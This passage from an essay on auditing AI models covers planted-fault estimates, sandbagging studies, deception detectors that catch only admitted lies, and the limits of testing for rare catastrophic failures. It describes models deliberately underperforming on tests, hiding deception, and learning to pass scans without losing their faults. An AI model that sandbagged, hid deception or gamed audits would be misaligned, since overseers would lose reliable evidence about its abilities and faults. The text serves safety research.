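Suppose auditors look for 20 planted faults and find 15, or 75 per cent. They also find six faults that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those six are about 75 per cent of the natural faults, so there are about eight in all and two remain. If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the six are about 37.5 per cent of a total of 16, and ten remain. The auditors can't tell from their results which estimate is right. The correlation in *How to train your model organism* is a reason for caution, since it means that a planted fault can be easy to find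 just because the model mentions it.

The problem is worse for faults that a model conceals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests to hide their abilities. The study had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often a method would succeed. The paper also warns that a method that identifies the sandbagging models when the answer is already known might not have done so beforehand.

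Nanda, Engels and colleagues see a similar danger in their proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only to admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any deception the model doesn't state. Amodei's plan to scan a model, treat it and scan it again could have the same problem, because the treatment might train the model to pass the scan without removing the fault.

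Ordinary testing is also limited, because ruling out rare failures takes many runs. To be 95 per cent sure that a failure occurs in fewer than one in N runs, a tester needs about 3N runs without a failure. If the threshold is one in 100 million, the tester needs about 300 million such runs.

Knowledge of how a model works could in principle reduce this number. Suppose researchers discover that a model fails only when two conditions inside it occur together, and that each occurs once in 10,000 runs. A million runs would contain each condition about 100 times, which is enough to estimate both rates. If the conditions are independent, the model fails in about

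1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

of runs, and the researchers can work this out without ever seeing a failure.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to do something like this for real models. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. This goes well beyond repairing known faults, but the Center still has to develop most of the methods it needs. A partial explanation could also make the estimate badly wrong. In the example, if the two conditions usually occurred together, the model could fail as often as once in 10,000 runs.
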